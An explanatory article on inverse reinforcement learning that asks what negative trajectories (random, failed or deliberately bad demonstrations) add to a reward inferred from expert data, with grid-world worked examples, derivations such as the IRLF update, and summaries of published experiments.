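# Inverse reinforcement learning from expert and negative trajectories: what the negative ones add to the inferred reward

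## What does inverse reinforcement learning infer from expert trajectories, and what does it leave undecided?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function from recorded behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action, high for those that help the task and low for those that harm it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. IRL is useful because people can often perform a task without being able to specify its reward function. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving. Drivers balance following distance, speed, choice of lane and distance from pedestrians, but few could say how much weight they give each one.

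*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces IRL back to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer of optimal control could recover the cost function behind it, and to economists of the 1970s, who tried to work out utility functions from people's actions. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides learning from demonstrations into behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly, and IRL, which looks for the objective behind them.

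Most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods learn only from expert trajectories, which are records of someone doing the task well. Others also use negative trajectories, which are given to the learner as examples of what not to reward and often come from an agent that acts at random. How much the negative trajectories can add depends on how much the expert trajectories already determine about the reward.

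### A grid with a goal and a hazard

Nearly all of this work describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state s, a full description of its situation, and picks an action a. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state s′, which depends only on the current state and action, and a reward function R assigns a number to the move. The agent chooses its actions using a policy π, which assigns a probability to every action in every state. The sequence of states and actions in one attempt at the task is a trajectory. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with the reward t steps after the start multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and usually makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. Gleave and Toyer (2022) give the full definitions in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse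 Reinforcement Learning*.

A grid of nine cells is enough to show most of what follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | empty | empty | empty |
| **2** | empty | empty | empty |
| **1** | start | hazard | goal |

The agent starts in A1 and can move up, down, left or right. A move into the outer wall leaves it where it was and counts as entering that cell again. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1, entering the hazard gives −1, and entering any other cell gives 0. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal. With γ = 0.9, the straight route through the hazard takes two moves and returns −1 + 0.9 = −0.1. The detour through A2, B2 and C2 takes four moves and returns 0.9³ = 0.729. The expert always takes the detour. An IRL learner is given the cells, the moves and the expert's detour, but not the rewards.

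### Why many rewards fit the same expert

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the problem its standard form: given optimal behaviour, find the reward function that it optimises. They first characterised every reward for which a given policy is optimal. Jordan Alexander explains their condition in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018). Let R list the reward of each state, let P₁ hold the transition probabilities under the expert's actions and Pₐ those under some other action a. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every such a,

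(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The factor (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state under the expert's policy. The inequality therefore requires that the expert's action lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action leads to. A reward of zero in every state satisfies it, because every policy then has the same return. Ng and Russell call this surplus of solutions degeneracy.

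Besides the zero reward, many sensible rewards also fit the expert's behavior. Suppose the learner knew that the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 in empty cells. The detour is then optimal as long as the hazard's reward h satisfies h + 0.9 ≤ 0.729. The detour therefore shows that h is at most −0.171, but doesn't determine whether it is −0.171, −1 or −1000.

Then there is shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that one can pick any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and replace the reward by

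R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

without changing which policies are optimal. Give C2, the cell above the goal, a potential of 0.5 and all other cells 0. The step into C2 now pays 0.45, and the step from C2 into the goal pays 0.5 where it used to pay 1. The new reward looks quite different from the old one, as if C2 were a small prize in itself. But the gain on entering, discounted by two steps, is 0.3645, the loss on leaving, discounted by three, is also 0.3645, and the return of the detour is still 0.729. Apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, shaping is the only change that is safe in this way without further assumptions about the task.

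Expert trajectories constrain the reward least in states the expert never visits. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved how much freedom remains even with unlimited trajectories from an optimal expert. The reward must make the expert's actions optimal in the states the expert visits. In other states it can take any value that doesn't make going there worthwhile. For example, the reward for each cell in the top row of the grid could be −1000 or 0.05. At 0.05, the route along the top would return about 0.71, which is still less than the detour returns. At 0.06 it would return more than the detour, so the expert's choice rules that value out. Skalse and colleagues exclude the all-zero reward by assuming that the expert sometimes takes every optimal action. Under a zero reward every action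 is optimal, so such an expert would wander.

An expert who acts with some randomness, and whose action probabilities the learner knows everywhere, narrows things down. Cao and colleagues show that for such an expert one can choose any function v of the state and find exactly one reward to match it:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)].

Here f is the reward, λ measures how strongly the expert favours randomness, and E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the next state. The last two terms are the shaping formula with its sign reversed. Counting the unknowns gives the same result. Nine cells with four moves each have 36 rewards, and the policy supplies 27 independent numbers, which leaves nine free, one per cell.

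Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity in the inferred reward is mostly harmless when computing a policy for the same environment, but can be ruinous in a changed one. An agent that maximises a reward with the hazard at −0.2 and the top row at −1000 will take the detour, just as the expert did. If a wall is then put around B2, the best remaining route under the true reward runs along the top row, but an agent maximising the inferred reward will go straight through the hazard. No number of the original expert trajectories would have exposed this mistake.

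Some kinds of extra data can reduce the ambiguity in the inferred reward. Cao and colleagues show that data from two experts with the same reward but different discount factors, or sufficiently different transition rules, can determine the reward up to an added constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a matrix rank condition that is practical to check. They also found that no number of experts is enough for some tasks, such as those with a variable that evolves regardless of what the agent does.

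### Feature expectations and maximum causal entropy

Most methods work without such data by restricting the form of the reward and then adding a rule for choosing among the candidates. The usual restriction is a linear reward, R = w·φ, where φ is a short list of features chosen in advance and w is a list of weights to learn. The grid needs only two features, entering the goal and entering the hazard. Rolland and colleagues note that a smaller set of features makes the reward easier to identify. In the grid, these two features rule out a separate reward for the top row. Whoever chose the features made that assumption, which is correct here, before seeing any trajectories.

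Abbeel and Ng define the feature expectations of a policy, μ(π), as the expected discounted total of each feature along its trajectories. The detour has feature expectations of 0.729 for the goal and 0 for the hazard, and the straight route has 0.9 and 1. Expected return is w·μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same return under any weights w, including the true, unknown ones. Abbeel and Ng can therefore guarantee a policy that performs close to the expert's, though they acknowledge that their algorithm may never find the expert's reward.

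Matching feature expectations still leaves several policies and several rewards to choose from. Maximum causal entropy IRL, which Ziebart introduced and which Gleave and Toyer describe as the most popular formulation, picks the most random of the matching policies. Its measure of randomness, causal entropy, is the expected discounted sum of −log π(a | s) over the steps of a trajectory. "Causal" means that each term depends only on what the agent knows when it acts. Plain maximum entropy over whole trajectories also counts the randomness of the environment, which biases it towards risky actions when outcomes are uncertain. The two methods coincide in the grid because it has no chance events.

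The solution has a compact form. With θ for the current weights, three equations define the policy:

Q(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

These are the soft Bellman equations, where Q is the value of taking an action and V is the value of being in a state. Ordinary planning would set V to the largest Q. These equations instead use the logarithm of summed exponentials, a softened maximum, so better actions get more probability and worse ones keep some. The method can therefore treat an expert's occasional slip as a random mistake. Otherwise, it could explain only experts who never slip.

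Learning then alternates between two steps. The first solves the soft Bellman equations for the current weights and computes the feature expectations of the resulting policy, μ(π). The second adjusts the weights, with a step size α and the expert's feature expectations μ_E:

θ ← θ + α(μ_E − μ(π))

The hazard's weight falls if the learner enters the hazard more often than the expert, and the goal's weight rises if the learner reaches the goal less often or later than the expert. The weights stop changing when the learner's feature expectations match the expert's. The same update maximises the likelihood of the expert's trajectories, and in that form it also works for nonlinear rewards, such as neural networks.

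### The comparison inside expert-only methods

The minus sign in that update means that the method learns from the difference between the expert and something else, even though the only labelled data come from the expert. Every expert-only method makes a comparison of this kind.

In the classical version it is every other policy. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, a system that writes reward functions as program code, summarise the classical objective as

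max over R, min over π, of J(π_E, R) − J(π, R),

where J is expected return and π_E the expert's policy. One looks for the reward under which the expert does best against its toughest rival. Taken literally, this does not remove the degeneracy. The expert's own policy is among the rivals, so the difference for the toughest one can never exceed zero, and the all-zero reward already attains that. Ng and Russell therefore added a preference for rewards that separate the expert's action from the next best one by as much as possible, subject to a limit on the size of the rewards.

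Abbeel and Ng also use a margin, measured against a growing list of specific policies. The list starts with one randomly picked policy. In each round, their algorithm finds the weights, of bounded length, under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. They point out that finding the weights is the same calculation as training a support vector machine, a standard classifier, with the expert labelled 1 and the learner's earlier policies labelled −1. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post on the website Arbital, likewise describes the inferred reward as a classifier that separates the expert from every strategy tried so far.

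In the grid, suppose the first policy on the list is the straight route, which enters the hazard that the expert avoids and reaches the goal sooner than the expert does. The reward that separates the two by the widest margin therefore penalizes the hazard heavily (−0.99) and the goal lightly (−0.17). Penalizing the goal is absurd, but nothing in the comparison contradicts it. The best policy for this reward stays away from both cells. Once that policy joins the list, the reward must also score the expert above a policy that never reaches the goal, and the weights become 0.74 for the goal and −0.67 for the hazard. The best policy is now the detour, and the algorithm stops. The goal's weight changed from negative to positive because a policy was added to the comparison, while the expert's data stayed the same.

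In maximum causal entropy IRL, the first comparison is even more informative. If the weights start at zero, all actions have equal soft value and the policy moves in the four directions with equal probability. The first update is therefore the expert's feature expectations minus those of a random agent. In the grid, the random agent's feature expectations are about 0.31 for the goal and 1.1 for the hazard, so the first update raises the goal's weight and lowers the hazard's. An agent that simply maximised the resulting reward would already take the detour. One update is rarely enough in larger tasks, so the later rounds matter there. These rounds compare the expert with a learner whose policy has moved closer to the expert's.

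The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends maximum-margin methods when one reward is clearly better than its alternatives and maximum-entropy methods when several rewards deserve weight. Both compare the expert's trajectories with ones the learner generates, which change as the inferred reward changes. A set of labelled negative trajectories is fixed before learning starts and may contain behaviour the learner would never have produced. The open question is what such a set adds to the comparison these methods already make.

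What negative trajectories add depends partly on where they come from. A random trajectory comes from an agent that is untrained or acts at random, and in the grid it mostly bumps into walls and strays into B1. A failed attempt comes from someone who tried to do the task, for instance by heading for the goal but cutting through the hazard. A deliberately bad trajectory comes from someone who pursued what the learner should avoid, so it goes to the hazard and stays there. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) considers the last two kinds: people fail as they learn to drive, and a non-expert can fail on purpose in a safe simulator. Sapora and colleagues start from random trajectories. Maximum causal entropy IRL, when its weights start at zero, already generates such trajectories to compare with the expert's in its first round, then moves on to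 others.

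## What does a negative trajectory say about the reward?

The same trajectory into the hazard could come from random behavior, a failed attempt or deliberately bad behavior, and each source supports a different conclusion about the reward. To draw any of them, a learner needs a likelihood, the probability that a given source would produce this trajectory if a given reward were the true one.

### One hazard trajectory, three possible sources

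In a simplified version of the grid, an agent can only reach the goal, wander, or enter the hazard. Three candidate rewards are the same for the goal and for wandering but differ for the hazard.

| Candidate reward | Return for reaching the goal | Return for wandering | Return for entering the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: harmless hazard | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2: harmful hazard | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| 3: desirable hazard | 4 | 0 | 4 |

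Suppose the expert produces each trajectory with probability proportional to exp(return), as in maximum entropy IRL. If the hazard is harmless, the expert reaches the goal with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + 1 + 1) = 0.965. If it is harmful, the probability is e⁴/(e⁴ + 1 + e⁻⁴) = 0.982. If it is desirable, the probability drops to 0.495, because the expert would enter the hazard as often as reach the goal. Eight expert trajectories that all reach the goal favour a harmful hazard over a desirable one by about 238 to 1, but over a harmless one by only (0.982/0.965)⁸, or about 1.15 to 1. The expert heads for the goal whether the hazard is harmful or harmless, so its behaviour barely depends on how bad the hazard is.

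A demonstrator who deliberately does what the learner should avoid can be modelled as optimising the inverted reward, with trajectory probabilities proportional to exp(−return). Such a demonstrator enters the hazard with probability 0.982 if it is harmful, but only 0.495 if it is harmless, because wandering would then serve just as well. A single deliberately bad trajectory into the hazard is therefore about 1.98 times as likely if the hazard is harmful as if it is harmless, which is as much evidence as about 39 expert trajectories would provide.

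A random agent picks each of the three trajectories with probability 1/3, whatever the reward. Its trips into the hazard are therefore no evidence for one reward over another, however many we observe. A learner can still use random trajectories to find out which states exist and how actions lead from one to another.

A judge can turn the random trajectory into evidence. Suppose a judge who knows the task labels a trajectory a failure if it earns less than half the best possible return. If the hazard were desirable, entering it would earn the best possible return, so the failure label rules out reward 3. The label does not distinguish a harmless hazard from a harmful one, because the judge would apply it in both cases. In many datasets there is no judge, and a trajectory counts as negative because a random agent produced it. The researcher then assumes that random behaviour does badly. That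 is usually true of long or delicate tasks, but a random agent in the nine-cell grid always reaches the goal eventually.

A common model of failed attempts makes a trajectory's probability proportional to exp(β × return), where the reliability β is lower than the expert's. The expert has β = 1, the random agent β = 0, and the deliberately bad agent β = −1. The table gives the probability that each agent enters the hazard.

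| Source of the trajectory | β | Harmless hazard | Harmful hazard | Desirable hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1 | 0.018 | 0.0003 | 0.495 |
| Failed attempt | 0.25 | 0.212 | 0.090 | 0.422 |
| Random agent | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Deliberately bad | −1 | 0.495 | 0.982 | 0.018 |

The failed attempt favours a harmless hazard over a harmful one by about 2.35 to 1, whereas the deliberately bad trajectory favours a harmful one. This is because people who are trying to do well run into a hazard more often when it does them little harm. A failure label would rule out a desirable hazard here too, but the evidence would still favour a harmless one over a harmful one.

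Mistaking one source for another can therefore be worse than discarding the data. Suppose the hazard is harmful, and a learner treats random trajectories as deliberately bad. Two thirds of them reach the goal or wander. The learner takes each of these as evidence that the hazard is harmless, by about 28 to 1, since a malicious agent would almost always enter a harmful one. The other third enter the hazard, and each of these favors the correct conclusion by only 1.98 to 1, so more data will make the learner more certain that the hazard is harmless.

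### Demonstrators with the opposite aim

Lee, Choi and Oh (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Leveraged Gaussian Processes*, designed their method to use deliberately bad demonstrators to get data from the low-reward states that experts rarely visit. They give each demonstrator a proficiency between −1 and +1, where +1 is an expert and −1 is a demonstrator who optimises the negative of the expert's reward.

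The method models the reward as a Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown function. Its kernel specifies how strongly the function's values at any two points are correlated. An ordinary kernel k₀ makes the rewards of similar states similar. Lee and colleagues multiply it by a factor that depends on the proficiencies l of the two demonstrators:

k = cos(π/2 × |lᵢ − lⱼ|) × k₀(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The factor is 1 between two experts. It is cos π = −1 between an expert and a demonstrator with proficiency −1, so what is good for one is bad for the other. If the demonstrator's proficiency is 0, the factor is cos(π/2) = 0 and the demonstrator's behaviour gives no information about the expert's reward, which agrees with the calculation for the random agent. The learner then searches for the reward that makes all the demonstrations most probable, each under its own demonstrator's version of the reward.

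Lee and colleagues tested the method in objectworld, a 32 × 32 grid scattered with coloured objects. A cell close to objects of both outer colours has a reward of 1, a cell close to only one particular colour has −2, and all others have 0. A move succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise goes in a random direction. Positive demonstrations came from the optimal policy, and negative ones from the optimal policy for the inverted reward. The score is the return an agent loses by following the policy learned from the inferred reward instead of the optimal policy, averaged over eight runs, so lower is better. Within each column, every row uses the same total number of demonstrations.

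| Demonstrations | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All positive | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 10% negative | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 30% negative | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 50% negative | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

The all-positive row shows results for an earlier Gaussian process method that uses only expert data. Replacing 30% of the demonstrations with negative ones lowered the loss at every size up to 320 demonstrations, but not at 640. Replacing half of them gave a higher loss than using only expert data at four of the seven sizes. The averages are noisy, though. In the 50% row, the loss rises from 0.17 to 0.43 when the number of demonstrations doubles from 40 to 80.

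The form of the reward mattered far more than the negative trajectories. Maximum entropy IRL, which was restricted to linear rewards, lost between 13.5 and 18.3 on the same task. The test also favours the method, which assumes that negative demonstrators try to maximise the exact opposite of the right reward. The demonstrators in the test did exactly that, but few real datasets contain such people.

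### Failed attempts as clues to success

Most people who fail at a task are trying to succeed. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, use a likelihood close to the β model above. They model each imperfect demonstrator as pursuing a biased reward and choosing actions with some noise, and they estimate both the bias and the noise from the data without being told who is skilled.

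Grollman and Billard (2011), in *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning from Failed Demonstrations*, assume that people are really attempting the task and try to correct their errors from one attempt to the next. If so, success probably lies near the failed attempts but not exactly on them. Their robot learns how to move, not a reward function, but an IRL method that made the same assumptions would put high reward around the failures.

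Grollman and Billard (2012), in *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations*, turn this idea into a probability distribution they call the donut. They subtract one bell curve from another with the same centre, leaving a distribution that is low at the centre, where the human failed, and high in a ring around it. The ring is wide where the human's attempts differ from one another and shrinks towards the human's own movement where they agree. The robot tries the most probable movement and, if it fails, adds it to the set of failures.

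Grollman and Billard tried their method, the donut, on two tasks in which the robot controlled a single joint: flipping a foam block so that it stood on end, and launching a ball into a basket with a catapult. Each run began with two failed human attempts and no reward signal. The robot succeeded after 4.2 tries on average for the block and 6.7 for the basket. Adding a reward signal let them compare the donut with PoWER, a standard method that searches around a weighted average of earlier attempts. The donut needed 7.67 tries for the basket against 11.00 for PoWER, and the number varied much less from run to run.

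The approach did poorly on harder problems. In a simulated minigolf game and an abstract search task, people chose up to four numbers per attempt, and Grollman and Billard compared several ways of using their failures. Searching near the person's last attempt, without avoiding the earlier ones, worked best overall. For one person this took 335 tries, while a version that placed a hole in the distribution at every failure took 6547. With another person's failures, searching near the last attempt took 198 tries and the version with holes took 59. People seem to improve from one attempt to the next, but their earlier failures were an unreliable guide. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, add that Grollman and Billard's method requires a person to sort the failures by whether they overshoot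 or undershoot the goal.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do infer a reward from failures. They observe that a failed grasp usually resembles a successful one until the last few steps, when the fingers land slightly off a stable grip. Their method uses the linear reward w·φ and the feature expectations that follow each action. If a demonstrator in state s was right to choose action a over another action a′, then the weights must satisfy

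w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, a′)) ≥ 0,

where μ(s, a) is the feature expectation after taking a in s. Each such inequality splits the space of possible weights in two and keeps one side, a half-space. The method computes the half-spaces implied by the successes, by the failures, and by the learner's current policy in the same states. A candidate reward gains probability when its policy's half-spaces resemble those of the successes and loses probability when they resemble those of the failures. The formula also has a term that favours rewards under which the demonstrated actions are valuable, and this term includes the actions in the failures. The method thus treats a failure partly as a sincere attempt and partly as something to differ from.

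Xie and colleagues had people guide a simulated robot through virtual reality controllers and used a physics engine to classify each grasp as a success or failure. They recorded 87 successes and 33 failures with a block, and 76 successes and 44 failures with a mug. To measure error, they defined a reward from the successes themselves and compared the rewards of the robot's trajectories with those of successful human ones. With two successes for every failure, their method's error was 0.78% for the block and 3.12% for the mug. Bayesian IRL, which lacks the failure term and learned from the successes alone, had errors of 7.15% and 8.42%.

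They also varied the mix while keeping the total fixed. Errors were lower at two to one than at one to one, then slightly higher again at four to one. This is weak evidence for a best ratio, because the methods that didn't use failures also had their lowest errors at two to one.

### Which part of a failure was wrong?

A failure label applies to a whole trajectory, but a reward function scores individual steps. Inverse reinforcement learning from failure, the method of Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, steers the learner away from failed trajectories. Lee and colleagues objected that a failed attempt may include behaviour worth copying. In the grid, someone who cuts through the hazard on the way to the goal makes one mistake and then does the right thing. A learner that lowers the reward of every cell on that route also lowers the reward of the goal.

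Researchers who train language-model agents face the same problem. *TRIAGE* (2026) describes an agent's failed purchase in a simulated online shop. The agent clicked on the wrong product at step 1, searched again at steps 4 and 5, clicked on the wrong product again at step 6 and finally bought it. A method that looks only at the outcome penalises the searches along with the clicks, so the agent also learns not to search again after a mistake. *TRIAGE* instead has a language model judge the role of each step, and its judgements matched a human's on 8 of the 11 steps in this example. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) finds that agents retry more often in runs that end in failure. Every retry in such a run receives the penalty, even one that worked, so the runs with the most retries produce the most undeserved penalties.

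Locating the mistake takes more information than the label. Grollman and Billard compare failures with one another, assuming that people were right where all the attempts agree and suspecting an error where they differ. This breaks down if everyone makes the same mistake. If every failed attempt in the grid cut through B1, the method would treat entering that hazard as correct. Xie and colleagues instead compare failures with successes, which works best with hard negatives, failures that differ from a success in only one or a few respects. Annotators can also mark the error directly. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) uses annotations of robot failures to identify the stages of a task where errors tend to occur, then trains the robot on the matching stages of successful demonstrations.

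### How much imperfect demonstrators narrow the reward

The methods above each pick out one reward or a probability distribution over rewards. Other work studies the feasible reward set, which contains every reward under which the expert's policy is optimal. *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) describes each reward in this set as a shaping term minus a penalty ζ(s, a). The penalty is zero for actions the expert takes. For other actions, it can be anything from 0 to 1/(1 − γ) if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Because the penalty can vary this much, the expert's detour in the grid could not show how bad the hazard is.

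Now add a second demonstrator whose policy π₂ is worse than the expert's by at most a known amount ξ, whatever state the two start from. A racing team might have such a bound for its test drivers. Poiani and colleagues prove that the penalties must then satisfy, for every starting state,

Σₛ d(s) Σₐ π₂(a | s) ζ(s, a) ≤ ξ,

where d(s) is the expected discounted number of visits the second demonstrator makes to state s. None of the terms is negative, so a limit on the sum limits every penalty in it. The second demonstrator adds nothing where the two policies agree, because the penalty there is zero already, and nothing at all if ξ is as large as 1/(1 − γ). The most informative demonstrator acts quite differently from the expert and does almost as well.

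In their example, each demonstrator makes a single choice. The expert takes action A1 and the second demonstrator takes A2, with rewards r₁ and r₂ between 0 and 1. The expert's choice shows that r₁ ≥ r₂. If the second demonstrator is known to earn at most 0.5 less than the expert, then r₁ − r₂ ≤ 0.5, which rules out a quarter of the remaining reward pairs. Learning this requires extra data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024), a preprint of the same work by Poiani and colleagues, shows that the number of samples needed can grow as the second demonstrator's choices become more random.

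A failure label instead means that a trajectory was at least a certain amount worse than the expert's. Poiani and colleagues note that their theorem carries over to this case with the inequality reversed. In the example, r₁ − r₂ ≥ 0.5 removes three quarters of the rewards, including the all-zero reward, which has been a problem for IRL from the start. An upper bound on the loss can never exclude that reward, because every policy has zero loss under it.

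But reversing the inequality brings back the credit problem. If a sum of penalties must be at least ξ, any one of them could account for the whole amount while the rest are zero. A random agent takes many actions in many states, so we learn little about any particular action from knowing that the agent did badly. The theorem also assumes full knowledge of the second demonstrator's policy and a gap that holds from every starting state, whereas a label covers a single trajectory.

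Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace the expert with several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared upper bound on how far it falls short of optimal. They keep only the rewards that satisfy every bound. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set. It always shrinks the set if the new bound is smaller than α/n, where α is the share of the new demonstrator's discounted time spent on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited, and n is the number of pairs visited so far. Kim and colleagues also prove that the set can approach the one an optimal expert would give even when no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided that together the demonstrators expose the flaws in every wrong reward.

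Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcut portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best possible return under the inferred reward. This gap shrank from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. With maximum entropy IRL it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method gives high reward to whatever the demonstrators do often, including their shared mistakes. The main weakness is that the approach relies on declared bounds, which are often unknown in practice. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while monitoring performance.

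A reward that is the same everywhere satisfies all of these constraints, even with good bounds. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the reward under which the demonstrators outperform a much worse policy by the widest margin, and they suggest using a uniformly random policy if nothing better is available. The random agent's behaviour is useful here because the researcher assumes it is bad.

### What no amount of behaviour can reveal

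Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and for any policy and any reward, some planner would produce that policy from that reward. Watching the person in more environments does not solve the problem, because the planner could account for the behaviour there as well.

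Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't find the right explanation by choosing the simplest one. Some of the simplest pairs are absurd, such as a person who has no preferences and just happens to act this way, or one who wants only to take exactly the actions observed. Worse, for every sensible pair (p, R) there is a pair (−p, −R), in which the person wants the opposite and plans as badly as possible. This second pair predicts the same behaviour and is about equally simple. In the grid, the expert who takes the detour could be someone who hates the goal, loves the hazard and gets every decision wrong.

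Their appendix gives a more natural example. Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confident play, that his hand is better. The call fits both accounts, so an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption to choose between them. This is a belief about what people want or how rational they are that does not come from observing behaviour.

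In expert-only IRL, calling someone an expert is such an assumption. The proficiencies used by Lee and colleagues are another. Reversing the signs of all the proficiencies and of the inferred reward would fit their demonstrations equally well, so the researcher has to supply the signs.

A failure label is a judgement of the result, so it implies that the failed trajectory earns less reward than a good one, whatever led the person or program to act that way. This rules out a reward that is zero everywhere and the reversed reward, under which the failure would score higher than the success. The same holds for a trajectory from a random agent, which has no aims to infer. The label does not show how much worse the failure was or which step caused it, and it is only as reliable as the judge. If a random agent's trajectory was never judged, the learner relies on the researcher's assumption that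 a random agent does the task badly.

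## How can a learner match the expert and move away from failures at once?

Inverse reinforcement learning from failure (IRLF), developed by Shiarlis and colleagues, extends maximum causal entropy IRL. The learner must still match the expert's feature expectations, but it must also move away from the feature expectations of a set of failed trajectories. Matching the expert gives the learner a definite target, whereas differing from failures leaves open how far to go and in which direction.

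As before, μ_E is the expert's feature expectations, and μ_F is now those of the failed trajectories. The expert and failed trajectories may start in different states, so IRLF computes the learner's feature expectations twice, once from the expert's starting states, written μ(π; E), and once from those of the failures, written μ(π; F). It counts features over a fixed number of steps, without discounting.

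### From a requirement to an update rule

The most direct approach is to require |μ_F − μ(π; F)| > m for every feature and make the margins m as large as possible. But the absolute value splits the permitted policies into separate groups. If the failed trajectories average 3 hazard contacts and the margin is 1, the learner must average either fewer than 2 contacts or more than 4. With twenty features, there could be about a million groups. Shiarlis and colleagues found that attempts to replace this requirement with a linear one soon became complicated and hard to interpret.

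They then considered dropping the requirement and adding a bonus for distance, c·(μ(π; F) − μ_F), where c is a list of adjustable weights. But the best c and the best policy depend on each other, so the learner would have to recompute its feature expectations every time the policy changed slightly during planning. The formula also lets c grow without limit.

The version they adopted gives the difference its own variable, z, and penalises a large c:

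maximise H(π) + c·z − (λ/2)‖c‖²

subject to μ(π; E) = μ_E and μ(π; F) − μ_F = z.

H(π) is the causal entropy and λ is a positive number that the user sets. For any z, the best c is z/λ, which turns the last two terms of the objective into ‖z‖²/(2λ). Among the policies that match the expert, the learner therefore looks for one that is random and far from the failures. A smaller λ gives the distance more weight.

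To solve the problem, we attach a list of multipliers to each requirement, w_E for the expert and w_F for the failures:

L = H(π) + c·z − (λ/2)‖c‖² + w_E·(μ(π; E) − μ_E) + w_F·(μ(π; F) − μ_F − z).

Setting the derivative with respect to z to zero gives c = w_F, and doing the same for c gives z = λc. So z = λw_F, and because z is the learner's difference from the failures,

w_F = (μ(π; F) − μ_F)/λ.

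The terms of L that still depend on the policy are its entropy, w_E·μ(π; E) and w_F·μ(π; F). Together they describe an agent that maximises entropy plus expected return under the reward

R(s, a) = (w_E + w_F)·φ(s, a).

The soft Bellman equations of expert-only IRL can therefore produce the policy as before, using the sum of the two lists of weights. The expert part keeps its old gradient step:

w_E ← w_E − α(μ(π; E) − μ_E).

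In each round, the algorithm plans with the current reward, computes the learner's feature expectations, updates w_E by one step, and recalculates w_F from its formula.

### One update, and why λ starts high

Suppose the learner averages 0.5 hazard contacts, the expert 0 and the failed trajectories 3.0. With a step size α of 0.1, the update lowers the expert part of the hazard's weight by 0.05. It sets the failure part to (0.5 − 3.0)/λ, which is −0.5 if λ is 5 and −2.5 if λ is 1.

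At λ = 1, the failure part is 50 times as large as the step in the expert part. A change that large can alter the policy sharply. The new policy changes the feature expectations, which in turn change w_F, so the learner may oscillate. Shiarlis and colleagues therefore start with a λ so large that the failures have little effect, then shrink it by a constant factor each round until it reaches a set minimum. Osa and colleagues describe this as finding good weights for the successes first and then turning to the failures.

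The formula implies another reason to start with a high λ. IRLF rewards distance from the failures in either direction. If an untrained learner hits the hazard 3.5 times, compared with 3.0 for the failures, its failure weight at λ = 1 is +0.5, which rewards hitting the hazard. A high λ gives the expert part time to bring the count below 3.0, after which the failure part penalizes hitting the hazard.

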